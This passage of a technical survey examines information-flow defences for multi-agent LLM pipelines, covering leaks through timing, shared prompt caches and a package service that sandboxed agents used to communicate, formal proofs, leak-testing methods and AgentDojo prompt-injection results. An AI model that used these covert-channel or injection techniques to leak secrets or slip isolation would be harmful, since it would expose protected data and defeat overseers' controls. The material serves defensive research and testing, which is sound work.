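Under this label, no executor could use the new weights if one training text depended on the March question. Even without that question, a model trained on all eight executors' answers would have a label that excludes them all, because none may read another plant's records. The company could instead train a separate adjustment for each executor, using only text that executor may read, or not train on pipeline outputs at all.

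The experiments on subliminal learning transferred preferences that a prompt had kept constant across thousands of responses. One question about a plant might produce only eight subquestions and a few answers, so the experiments do not show that the identity of plant 5 would survive the filter. Secrets that persist across runs are a more plausible concern. If the decomposer's prompt always mentions a plan to leave the south, that plan could influence thousands of subquestions before anyone trains on them. A simpler risk is that the filter misses a phrase like "the site with the harbour" and the executors learn it like any other training text.

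Other shared services can connect runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents, working in separate sandboxes, communicated through a service meant only to provide software packages. The agents could also write to the service, and one run could read what another had written. Labels inside each run would not have tracked these messages unless the harness had also labelled the service's stored data.

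Timing can reveal a secret even if every word is harmless. If the decomposer takes longer to process a leased plant and the harness calls the executors as soon as it finishes, a timestamp in their contexts may hint at the kind of plant under review. A shared prompt cache can create a similar channel. A provider may save its intermediate computations for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text, so the second response begins sooner. An executor that can send prompts to the same service and time the responses could try the decomposer's usual instructions followed by "Should we close plant 1?", then the same with plant 2, and so on. An unusually fast response could show which question the decomposer had received. This would work only if the executor and the decomposer shared a cache that distinguished prompts differing by a single number. LLMbda does not represent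 response times, and FlowSeal excludes side channels, so neither system's guarantees cover this attack. The provider can prevent it by keeping a separate cache for each label. The harness can hide how long the decomposer took by starting the executors at a fixed time, late enough for the decomposer to have finished whichever plant is under review.

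## Checking the claim by proof, by type and by test

A designer who has closed every channel they can think of still has to convince a reviewer that the claim about the executor holds. A proof can cover every run of a program, but only within the proof's mathematical model. A type checker can reject a leaking plan before it runs, but it checks only the code it is given. A test runs the real pipeline, including parts nobody modelled, but it can miss rare leaks or ones nobody looked for.

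### The proof behind LLMbda

LLMbda proves as its main theorem that every program in its language satisfies TIPNI, the form of noninterference in which outcomes under two secrets may differ only because some runs don't finish. The proof compares a run under each secret with a third, "skipping" run, which omits any part of the computation that the observer cannot read.

Smith and Alpízar had proved a similar result for simpler programs by deleting the secret parts from the program's text. This doesn't work for an agent, because some of its code and labels don't exist until a model writes them. Garby and colleagues therefore delete the secret parts while the program runs, using a second set of 76 execution rules. When a program applies a function whose label the observer may read, the function runs as usual. Otherwise the rules evaluate the argument, skip the function's body, and return an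 empty record with the function's label.

A lemma called Confinement shows why this removes nothing visible. If a secret influenced the decision to carry out a step, the step's result carries the secret's label, and the step cannot change a conversation that the observer may read. An observer might notice such a step only if it fails to finish.

Suppose a model that has never seen the plant's name writes a common question, which is X or Y with equal probability. The harness then enters a branch that tests the plant's name, and under plant 3 this branch crashes whenever the question is Y. The visible results are X in 50% of runs under plant 3, and X or Y in 50% each under plant 5. The skipping run never enters the branch, so it produces X and Y in 50% of runs each, whichever plant the company named. Write μ₃ and μ₅ for the probabilities in the ordinary runs, and ω₃ and ω₅ for those in the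 skipping runs. The proof then comes down to one line:

μ₃ ≤ ω₃ = ω₅ ≥ μ₅.

Since ω₃ and ω₅ are the same, they serve as the single ω that the definition of TIPNI requires.

Lean has checked every step of this argument, but it cannot check that the definitions match what a designer needs. A reviewer still has to read them and, in particular, check which observer they describe.

### From the rules to the running program

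A proof about a language's rules does not rule out bugs in the software that runs it, such as the skipped-assignment leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. They also wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean and proved that it follows the language's rules.

The interpreter is an ordinary deterministic function. Besides the program, it takes a step limit and an oracle, which is a table that gives the model's response to the first request, the second request and so on, for every possible conversation. Theorem 3 supposes that someone fills in the table at random before the run, drawing each entry independently with the model's own probabilities. It then states that, for every possible result,

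Pr(result under the rules) = Pr(the interpreter returns that result, given enough steps).

TIPNI therefore holds for the program that calls the model. During a live run, the interpreter sends a network request whenever it needs an entry from the table. The proof treats this network code as an unknown function, so nobody has verified the code.

The theorems do not assume that the model is honest or that its responses parse into harmless code. They do leave several other things to trust:

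- **Labels on the sources**, such as the secret label on the plant's name.
- **Checks at the sinks**, the points where data leaves the program. For a claim about an executor, the call to the executor is one of them.
- **Data sources inside the program.** In Garby and colleagues' banking agent, the account and the files are values that the program itself holds. A search service that logs queries and later returns them is outside the model, so the theorem does not cover it.
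- **Independent samples.** A provider that answers a repeated prompt from a store of earlier answers violates this assumption.
- **The machinery**, meaning Lean, the network code and the computer they run on.

### Rejecting a plan by its type

LLMbda enforces its labels by stopping a run, and a stopped run can reveal a secret. A type checker avoids this by examining the program before it runs. A type describes the kind of value an expression produces, such as a number or a piece of text. In some languages, it also describes what the expression may do while it runs.

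ELBA, the Haskell system that Zhou and colleagues built, uses this second kind of type. In their bibliography example, an agent may write a reference to a file only if the reference came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that queries DBLP can create them. The agent's whole program must have the type `BibIO`, which permits three library functions and any computation without side effects. If the model writes a program that calls Haskell's general file-writing function, the types don't match, so ELBA rejects the program before any of its tool calls run, returns the error to the model and asks for another version.

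A programmer could similarly enforce design A, in which every executor gets the same question. The library would offer the decomposer a single function, `askAll`, which accepts only a question from a fixed list and sends it to all eight executors. Even a decomposer that had read the plant's name could not write a program that called executor 5 alone. It could still signal by choosing a particular question or sending none. A list of three questions would therefore give it four choices, enough to convey up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits each time it could call the function.

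For information-flow labels, however, ELBA relies on LIO, an existing Haskell library that compares labels while the program runs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that reads an untrusted web page and then writes to the user. This program passes the type checker, but LIO stops it at the write. The types guarantee only that the program cannot bypass LIO, so a stopped run can still leak information.

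Zhou and colleagues prove a soundness theorem: any property Haskell guarantees for well-typed programs still holds when those programs call agents. In the proof, they replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the response and evaluates it, then show that the new program makes the same tool calls as the old one. The theorem adds nothing to Haskell's existing guarantees, and two of its simplifications matter for executors. It counts only tool calls with visible side effects, which excludes prompts to subagents, so it does not by itself limit what a subagent reads. It also treats the model as a fixed function with no randomness. Where a property needs a deterministic model, Zhou and colleagues suggest storing and reusing the model's responses, but this would break the independence that Theorem 3 assumes.

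### Checking information flow before the run

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents tacit, a system that also checks the flow of secrets before a program runs. It uses capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala programming language. A program needs a capability, which is an ordinary value, for each action that affects the outside world, such as writing to a file. The type of every function lists the capabilities that the function can use.

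Secrets sit inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can compute with a wrapped value only by passing a function to `map`, which accepts only functions that use no capabilities and wraps the result again. Suppose that `subquestion` is a file that executor 5 will read:

```
val plant: Classified[String] = readClassified("plant.txt")

plant.map(p => p.trim)                       // accepted
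plant.map(p => { subquestion.write(p); p })  // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the last line because the function can write to a file. It checks every branch of a function, not just the one a run would take, so it would also reject a function that called executor 5 only if `p` was "plant 5". Design B calls only the executor for the plant under review, so it fails the check whichever plant the company named.

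The observer in Odersky and colleagues' work is a model, so it resembles an executor more closely than the observer in FIDES does. This cloud-hosted model writes the code and must never receive classified text. If its code prints a classified value, the model receives a placeholder, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. A trusted local model may receive classified text, but its answers stay classified. If the decomposer were that trusted model, its subquestions would be classified and could not go to the executors without a release. Taint tracking gives the same result for design C.

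The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, and a library of about 1,000 lines. It also requires the trusted model to keep nothing between calls. Programmers can mark a library module as safe without the compiler checking it, but they must then justify the mark themselves. The system does not cover timing, so code inside `map` could take longer for one plant than for another. The type checker also does not check external commands that the agent starts, which are limited only by a list of permitted commands.

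Machine-checked proofs exist for the core of capture checking, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one in Lean for an extension that sorts capabilities into kinds. These proofs cover only small mathematical versions of Scala. Odersky and colleagues do not yet have an argument that safe mode, the restricted form of Scala in which agents write their code, provides its intended guarantees. Garby and colleagues point out that neither ELBA nor tacit has a machine-checked theorem about the whole system, although both benefit from using a mature compiler.

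Without such a theorem, it helps to test the checker itself. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes another Scala system for agents, reports about 400 test cases that need no model. Each case pairs existing code with a generated snippet, and the compiler should either accept the pair or reject it before it runs. A pipeline reviewer could write similar cases from known leaks, such as design B, Fenton's program and a prompt with the plant's name pasted into it.

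### Why one log is not enough

Neither kind of check can clear a subquestion that the decomposer worded after reading the root question. If the company decides to send the subquestion anyway, the only check left is to measure how much its wording depends on the secret.

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) explains why a log of one run cannot show whether the claim holds. Some requirements, such as "the harness never opens the payroll file", are true or false of each run taken alone. Noninterference is a requirement on a set of runs, because it compares what happened with what would have happened under another secret. A log in which executor 5 receives "Summarise this plant's output" is consistent with design A, but also with a decomposer that asks about output only when plant 5 is not under review.

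Nor do many logs settle it, as Pandey and colleagues proved, if nobody knows which secret lay behind each one. The tester therefore has to choose the secret, in this way:

1. Fix the records, the harness code, the model version and its settings. Write one root question with a gap for the plant's name.
2. Before each run, pick the plant at random. If all the runs for plant 3 took place in the morning and all those for plant 5 in the afternoon, a change in the provider's service could look like a leak.
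3. Record everything the executor receives, including tool results, the time of the call and any repeated calls. If the executor receives nothing, record that as an outcome.
4. Train a distinguisher, a program that guesses the plant from the record, on some of the runs. It can be a simple text classifier or a language model with examples.
5. Count how often it guesses correctly on the runs it has not seen.

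This procedure separates a leak from a good guess. The executor's records are the same in every run, so a distinguisher that used only the records could not tell which of two equally likely plants was present, and it would be right half the time.

Two controls show whether the test works. If the tester shuffles the plants' names among the training runs, the distinguisher's accuracy should fall to chance. If the tester adds a known leak, such as an extra comma whenever plant 5 is under review, the distinguisher should detect it.

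Design A needs none of this when its harness is deterministic. Eight runs, one for each plant, show whether the plant changes the context. They cover every possible plant, but only for one set of records, and a harness that shortens long records might behave differently with another set.

### Three hundred guesses about design C

Suppose that plants 3 and 5 are the only candidates in design C and are equally likely. A distinguisher reads executor 5's context in 300 new runs and names the right plant in 165 of them, or 55%. The usual 95% interval is

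0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 300) = 0.55 ± 0.056,

which runs from about 49% to 61%. The distinguisher's advantage is twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing at random gives 0 and certainty gives 1. Here the estimate is 0.10, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.21. The test does not exclude zero.

The advantage is useful because it connects to the statistical distance Δ, which Lemma 5 in the LLMbda paper bounds. The best possible distinguisher always names the plant under which the context is more likely. If μ and ν are the probabilities of each context under the two plants, counting "no call" as a context, its accuracy is

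½ Σ max(μ(q), ν(q)) = (1 + Δ) / 2.

The best distinguisher has an advantage of exactly Δ, and no other distinguisher has a larger one. A test can therefore establish a lower bound on Δ but not an upper bound.

More runs make the estimate for this distinguisher more precise. To fix its accuracy to within one percentage point takes about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600

guesses, and halving the margin again would take four times as many. Merely detecting a leak can take fewer. If the true accuracy is 55%, about 780 guesses give an 80% chance of excluding 50%. If it is 51%, the same chance requires nearly 20,000.

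Overall accuracy is a poor way to find a rare leak. Suppose that one revealing question appears in 2% of runs under plant 5 and never under plant 3, and that the contexts are otherwise alike. Even the best distinguisher would be right only 51% of the time. But in 9,600 runs the question would appear about 96 times, always under plant 5, which leaves no real doubt that there is a leak. A tester should also look at the runs in which the distinguisher was most confident, and confirm any pattern on new runs.

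A distinguisher may fail because it is a bad one. For example, the decomposer might always write "Summarise output and costs" for plant 3 and "Summarise costs and output" for plant 5. A classifier that only counts words would score 50%, because both instructions contain the same words, while an executor that had learned the pattern could identify the plant every time. A report of a failed test should therefore state which distinguisher was used, how many runs it was trained on and the interval for its accuracy.

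### Estimating the best possible guess

In *F-BLEAU* (2019), Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi try to rely less on one distinguisher. They treat the system as a black box, run it with chosen secrets, and estimate the lowest error rate that any guesser could achieve. Min-entropy leakage, which compares the chance of a correct guess before and after the observation, follows from that rate. If the lowest error rate in the two-plant example were 45%, the chance of a correct guess would rise from 50% to 55%, and the leakage would be log₂ (0.55 / 0.50), or about 0.14 bits.

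The older method counts how often each output occurs with each secret. It fails on free text because a decomposer may never write the same subquestion twice. F-BLEAU uses nearest-neighbour rules, which guess the secret from the most similar recorded outputs. Some of these rules also work on continuous measurements such as response times. With enough examples, suitable versions approach the lowest possible error for any system, but nobody can say in advance how many examples a particular system needs. For subquestions, the tester must also define "similar". If two questions that reveal different plants count as similar, the estimate of leakage will be too low.

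### Planted strings

A cheaper test plants a recognisable string and searches for it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, use this method to test agents. In their confidentiality test, the agent retrieves text that contains a canary, a unique string belonging to a customer whose data the caller may not see. A leak occurs if the string appears in the agent's response. Each such run has a control with the same task but without the canary, and the measure is

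(share of attacked runs with the string) − (share of control runs with the string).

They also define an advantage for a general distinguisher, but as the distance between its accuracy and one half. An accuracy of 55% is an advantage of 0.05 on their scale and 0.10 on the scale used for design C, so a reviewer has to check which scale a report uses.

Alpay and Alpay compared six classes of defence on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. One of their measures, channel closure, records whether a defence removed the secret string before the model read its input. A warning in the prompt can make the model less likely to repeat a secret, but it never closes the channel. They conclude that filtering data by source, restricting the available actions and validating the output can enforce a boundary that a prompt can only describe.

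Closure matters more than the response when the observer is an executor. Alpay and Alpay bound the risk of a forbidden action by

r × (q × p + (1 − q) × δ),

where q is the chance that the defence leaves the string in the input, p the chance that the model then emits it, δ the chance that the model invents it unseen, and r the chance that a final check misses it. If q is 10%, p is 50%, r is 20% and δ is negligible, the risk is 1%. But if the string is a secret that the executor must not learn, the relevant figure is q. The executor has read the secret in 10% of runs, whatever it writes afterwards.

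For the eight plants, a tester could put an invented plant name, or canary, in the root question and search every executor's context for it. A single hit proves a leak, so the test catches a harness that pastes the question into the wrong prompt. It would miss a leak such as "What severance pay would this plant owe?", which doesn't contain the invented name. Alpay and Alpay warn that finding no canary does not prove zero leakage, because a model can paraphrase a secret or reveal something correlated with it.

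### A reviewer's checklist

1. Write down the secret and its possible values, the executor or group of executors in question, everything they receive, and what stays fixed. Reject evidence about a different observer, such as someone who reads only the final answer.
2. For each source, find out who chose its label and how the harness treats text without one.
3. Find every line of code that can call an executor, including those in retry loops and error handlers. Check that a label test comes before each call and that no decision to call depends on the secret.
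4. For each theorem, ask what it assumes about the model, the tools and the provider, and whether the deployed system meets those assumptions. Confirm that the proof covers the software that runs and not only a description of it.
5. Give the tracker or type checker programs that leak on purpose, and see whether it refuses them.
6. List every deliberate release, with the number of values it can take (including no message at all) and the person or code that chose it.
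7. For a paired-run test, check that only the secret varied, that the tester picked it at random, and that the records include missing calls and times.
8. Ask for the number of guesses on unseen runs, the interval around the accuracy, and the results of both controls. Treat a failed distinguisher as evidence about that distinguisher.
9. Search the executors' contexts for planted strings, and treat any hit as a failure.
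10. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the prompts or the harness, and ask whether anyone has trained the executors' model on text from earlier runs.

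## What enforcement costs and what it stops

A harness that enforces labels stops some useful work along with the attacks. Most researchers measure both effects on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Its scores record whether an agent completes its tasks and whether it resists hostile text. They do not measure what information each model call receives, so a system could copy the user's whole request into every quarantined call and still get a perfect score.

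### How AgentDojo scores an agent

The agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank account or Slack. There are 97 user tasks, such as finding the Slack channel with the fewest messages and adding Alice to it. In an attacked run, data that the agent may read, such as an email or a file, contains a planted instruction to carry out one of the attacker's goals for that setting, such as sending the attacker money. Girrens and Wang paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 949 attacked runs, 560 of them in the workspace. After each run, code written for that task checks whether the user's goal was met, and a separate check covers whether the attacker's goal was met.

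These checks produce both false positives and false negatives. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful and found that in some, the policy had blocked the tool call before it ran. In others, the agent had done something the policy allowed, such as adding a calendar event without participants, or had only repeated the attacker's praise for a hotel.

AgentDojo can also credit an agent for a guess. In one banking task, the user asks for the price of a New Year's gift. The task was meant to require reading the transaction descriptions, which one of the planners that Costa and colleagues tested could not do. Only one transaction was dated 1 January, so the planner gave that amount, and AgentDojo marked the task as complete.

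### FIDES with GPT-4o

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their planner, in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o, so their results describe a much older model than those in use now. Their attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them. A basic planner, which reads every tool result directly, carried out 152 attacks after they removed the misjudged cases. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, and with its policy checks switched off it carried out 21, because the planner could still reveal a variable and obey the text inside. With the checks on, neither planner carried out any. (These are counts, and the paper does not give the number of attempts behind them.)

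The labels made that zero easier to reach. AgentDojo's data has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields an attacker would use.

The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. This table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, with an average that weights the four settings equally:

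| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The checks alone stopped every attack, so the main benefit of FIDES's variables is that they let the agent complete tasks the checks would otherwise block. They enabled no such tasks in travel, where the policy lets many tools run even after the agent has read untrusted text. FIDES mostly lost tasks there because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with checks on, and its average over the four settings rose to 60.8%, compared with 44.4% for the basic planner.

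### Attacks that planning first already defeats

Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI, their LLMbda agent, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks in 2026. They ran each task three times without an attack, for 48 runs per model. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of the 48. They also reran CaMeL, which completed 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on.

With only 16 tasks, the difference between 36 and 32 means little. The 95% interval around RANDORI's 75% is about plus or minus 19 percentage points. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without policies slightly outscored RANDORI, 34 to 31.

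The difference between 36 and 18 is larger, but the two systems don't enforce the same rules. RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner is allowed to endorse untrusted data when a task seems to need it. When Garby and colleagues removed that option, RANDORI's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26, still above CaMeL's 18 with the same model. The missing policies may explain some of the remaining gap.

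The security test paired each of the 16 tasks with nine attacks, which makes 144 pairs, and ran every pair three times on each of three models. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs, both with GPT-5.2. In 97 of the pairs (a number unrelated to AgentDojo's 97 tasks), the attack needs a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, for example, the plan has no step that sends money, and text that arrives later can't add one. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains the kind of step the attacker needs, so only these pairs depend on label enforcement. An attack on a plan that pays a bill, for instance, may only need to change the account number.

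Planning first can fail even in the 97 easier pairs. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with CaMeL's policies off, the planner wrote a program with a loop that could call any tool the file named. The plan was fixed before the agent read the file, as the design requires, but it left the important decisions to the file's author.

Even the 47 harder pairs are a weak test of enforcement. With its policies off, CaMeL resisted all 141 attacks in this group with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. Across both groups of pairs and both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with policies off, and in none of the 588 with policies on. On this benchmark, the policies stopped attacks that had succeeded in less than 1% of runs, but they also kept CaMeL from completing nearly half of the tasks it had completed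 without them.

Perfect scores are also weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because three runs of the same pair are not independent tests. Garby and colleagues therefore treat the 47 pairs as the sample. With that sample size, resisting all 141 attacks is consistent with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

Other results from 2026 show a similar pattern. Girrens and Wang tested SPA in all four settings. Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with ELBA, their Haskell system, on the Slack tasks, using three wordings of each attack.

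| System and model | Setting | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | All four | 53.0% | 29.0% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |
| ELBA, GPT-5.4 | Slack | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 0 of 315 | 0 of 315 |
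| CaMeL, GPT-5.4 | Slack | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 0 of 315 | 0 of 315 |

Across the four models Zhou and colleagues tested, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Part of ELBA's lead may come from its policy, which lowers an agent's privileges to match the source of whatever it has just read. The lead was much smaller in an earlier comparison, which Garby and colleagues quote under the name TypeGuard, where ELBA completed 8 tasks and CaMeL 7.

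### When the model obeys the attacker

Without policies, ELBA lets a model read untrusted data and then call tools, yet all four models still resisted every standard attack. The models were recent, and AgentDojo's attacks date from 2024. A determined attacker would probably do better. Zhou and colleagues cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

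They therefore ran a harsher test, in which any model call that reads an attack obeys it. In ELBA, a subagent reads all outside data. Its prompt normally contains a task followed by the data. Whenever the data contained the phrase that marks AgentDojo's attack, the modified harness dropped the task and gave the subagent only the attacker's text. For each model, they ran the 105 pairs of Slack tasks and attacks seven times, for 735 runs.

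Between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks succeeded with policies off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with any model with policies on. AgentDojo had counted 29 more as successes for opening a fixed web address, but Zhou and colleagues checked each one and found no security violation. Agents again completed the user's task less often with policies on, in 294 to 351 of the runs, compared with 494 to 558 with policies off.

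This is much better evidence for enforcement than the standard scores because it doesn't depend on the model's resistance. A designer could test a pipeline similarly by forcing the decomposer to write the secret into every subquestion, then checking whether the harness lets any reach an executor. If the harness stops them all, it can keep that text from the executors even when the decomposer misbehaves, although its refusals could still reveal something.

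### Hiding data and refusing actions

Hiding data from a planner can make a task harder, and refusing an action can make it impossible. In experiments that measure these effects separately, refusing actions lowers task completion more if the model is capable enough. With o1, the basic planner without checks completed 84.0% of tasks on average. Hiding untrusted data lowered this to 77.6%, and then turning on the checks that refuse actions lowered it to 60.8%. GPT-4o lost more from hiding data (from 84.3% to 60.6%) than from the checks that followed, because it often confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model.

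Girrens and Wang separately measured how hiding stored values from later planners and adding label checks affect task completion. They split each AgentDojo task into a conversation of two to five requests, where later requests depend on what the agent found earlier. SPA completed 65.9% of these conversations when later planners could read the stored values, and 62.5% when they saw only descriptions. Adding label checks to the descriptions-only setup reduced completion to 35.3%. In single-request tests, the checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input.

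Enforcement can add very little overhead when the rule fits the task. Zhou and colleagues had agents compile reference lists on 100 computer science topics. ELBA let its agent write only entries from DBLP, and none of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong and made about four times as many model calls, though its different tools may explain many of the extra calls. On AgentDojo, however, ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because ELBA calls the model again after reading data.

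An executor that only answers a question may have no risky action to refuse, so the relevant measure is how much performance drops when information is hidden. But the planners in these experiments all had the user's full request. The closest evidence for the eight plants comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Their executors never saw the root question, and their pipeline scored about four percentage points below ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

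### Following a false document

The two attacks that succeeded against RANDORI paired the same user task with the same injected request. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent pays the attacker. Label checks didn't stop the payment because the plan had endorsed the file's contents. Without that endorsement, the agent could not have paid a genuine bill either.

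SPA's four failures with checks off were also on a task that tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was on a task of this kind too, though CaMeL's threat model excluded such attacks.

Garby and colleagues argue that an agent could stop this attack only by judging that the file's text is suspicious, which a label cannot do. They point out that four independent systems (RANDORI, CaMeL, FIDES and the Scala system tacit) were left with the same few failures, which they interpret as "the semantic limit of information-flow defences".

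However, the four systems' own reports do not show a failure common to all four. Only RANDORI and CaMeL made payments because of a false document. CaMeL, FIDES and tacit share a case from the travel tasks, where an agent quotes hotel reviews word for word. One review contains the attacker's text, so AgentDojo's search for that text counts the quotation as a successful attack. This is a fault in the scoring, not evidence about what flow control can do.

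Flow control can also stop the false document. RANDORI blocked the attack when its planner could not endorse anything, and SPA blocked it with checks on. In FIDES, reading the file makes the context untrusted, which blocks the payment, a result Costa and colleagues count as intended. But all three then also refuse to follow a genuine document. The limit is therefore narrower than Garby and colleagues suggest. A rule based on labels cannot accept a true document while refusing a false one with the same label.

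More detailed labels could sometimes separate the two. Suppose the file system recorded who last changed each file. A bill from the user's landlord would then have a different label from a file that a stranger had overwritten, and a policy could allow payments based only on text from the landlord. But if the landlord lied, or someone took over the landlord's account, the label would still look right. Catching that would take another check, such as limiting payments to new accounts or having a person confirm the amount.

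Confidentiality labels have the same limit in design C, where a harmless subquestion and a revealing one carry the same label.

### Deployment at Microsoft

Microsoft includes a version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on, according to its May 2026 post *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. By default, the feature then hides every untrusted tool result in a variable, and a quarantined model answers questions about the text. Developers can also bar a tool from running once untrusted text has entered the context, or allow it to receive only public data. The framework checks these limits before each call and can either block a call that breaks them or ask a person to approve it.

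The protection depends on developers labelling their data sources, because the framework treats data from any unlabelled source as trusted and public. Microsoft lists this as a known limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Another limitation is label creep, which lasts for the rest of the run unless the developer removes the untrusted text from the context.

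Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and keys and post its contents as a public comment. In the walkthrough, the developer has turned off the hiding of untrusted text, so the model reads the instruction and may follow it. The framework lets the model read the file, but it labels the contents private and blocks the comment because comments may contain only public data.

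Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experiments with other products. The server that connects agents to GitHub can now label text it returns from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, can enforce such labels when an experimental flag is turned on, but so far only for some tools. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels, including lists of permitted readers, to the results of servers that don't supply their own. Both accounts come from Microsoft, and neither gives test results for the released software or cites an independent assessment.

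A designer would need lists of permitted readers to keep one plant's records from the other plants' executors, but the policy that uses the lists matters as much as the labels. Microsoft's sample policy for messages in Teams, its workplace chat service, allows a message if everyone in the channel may read the content. It also applies robust declassification, which here allows any message written in a trusted context, whoever the readers are. A decomposer that had read only the manager's question would be working in a trusted context, so under this policy its subquestions could reveal the name of the plant to every executor.
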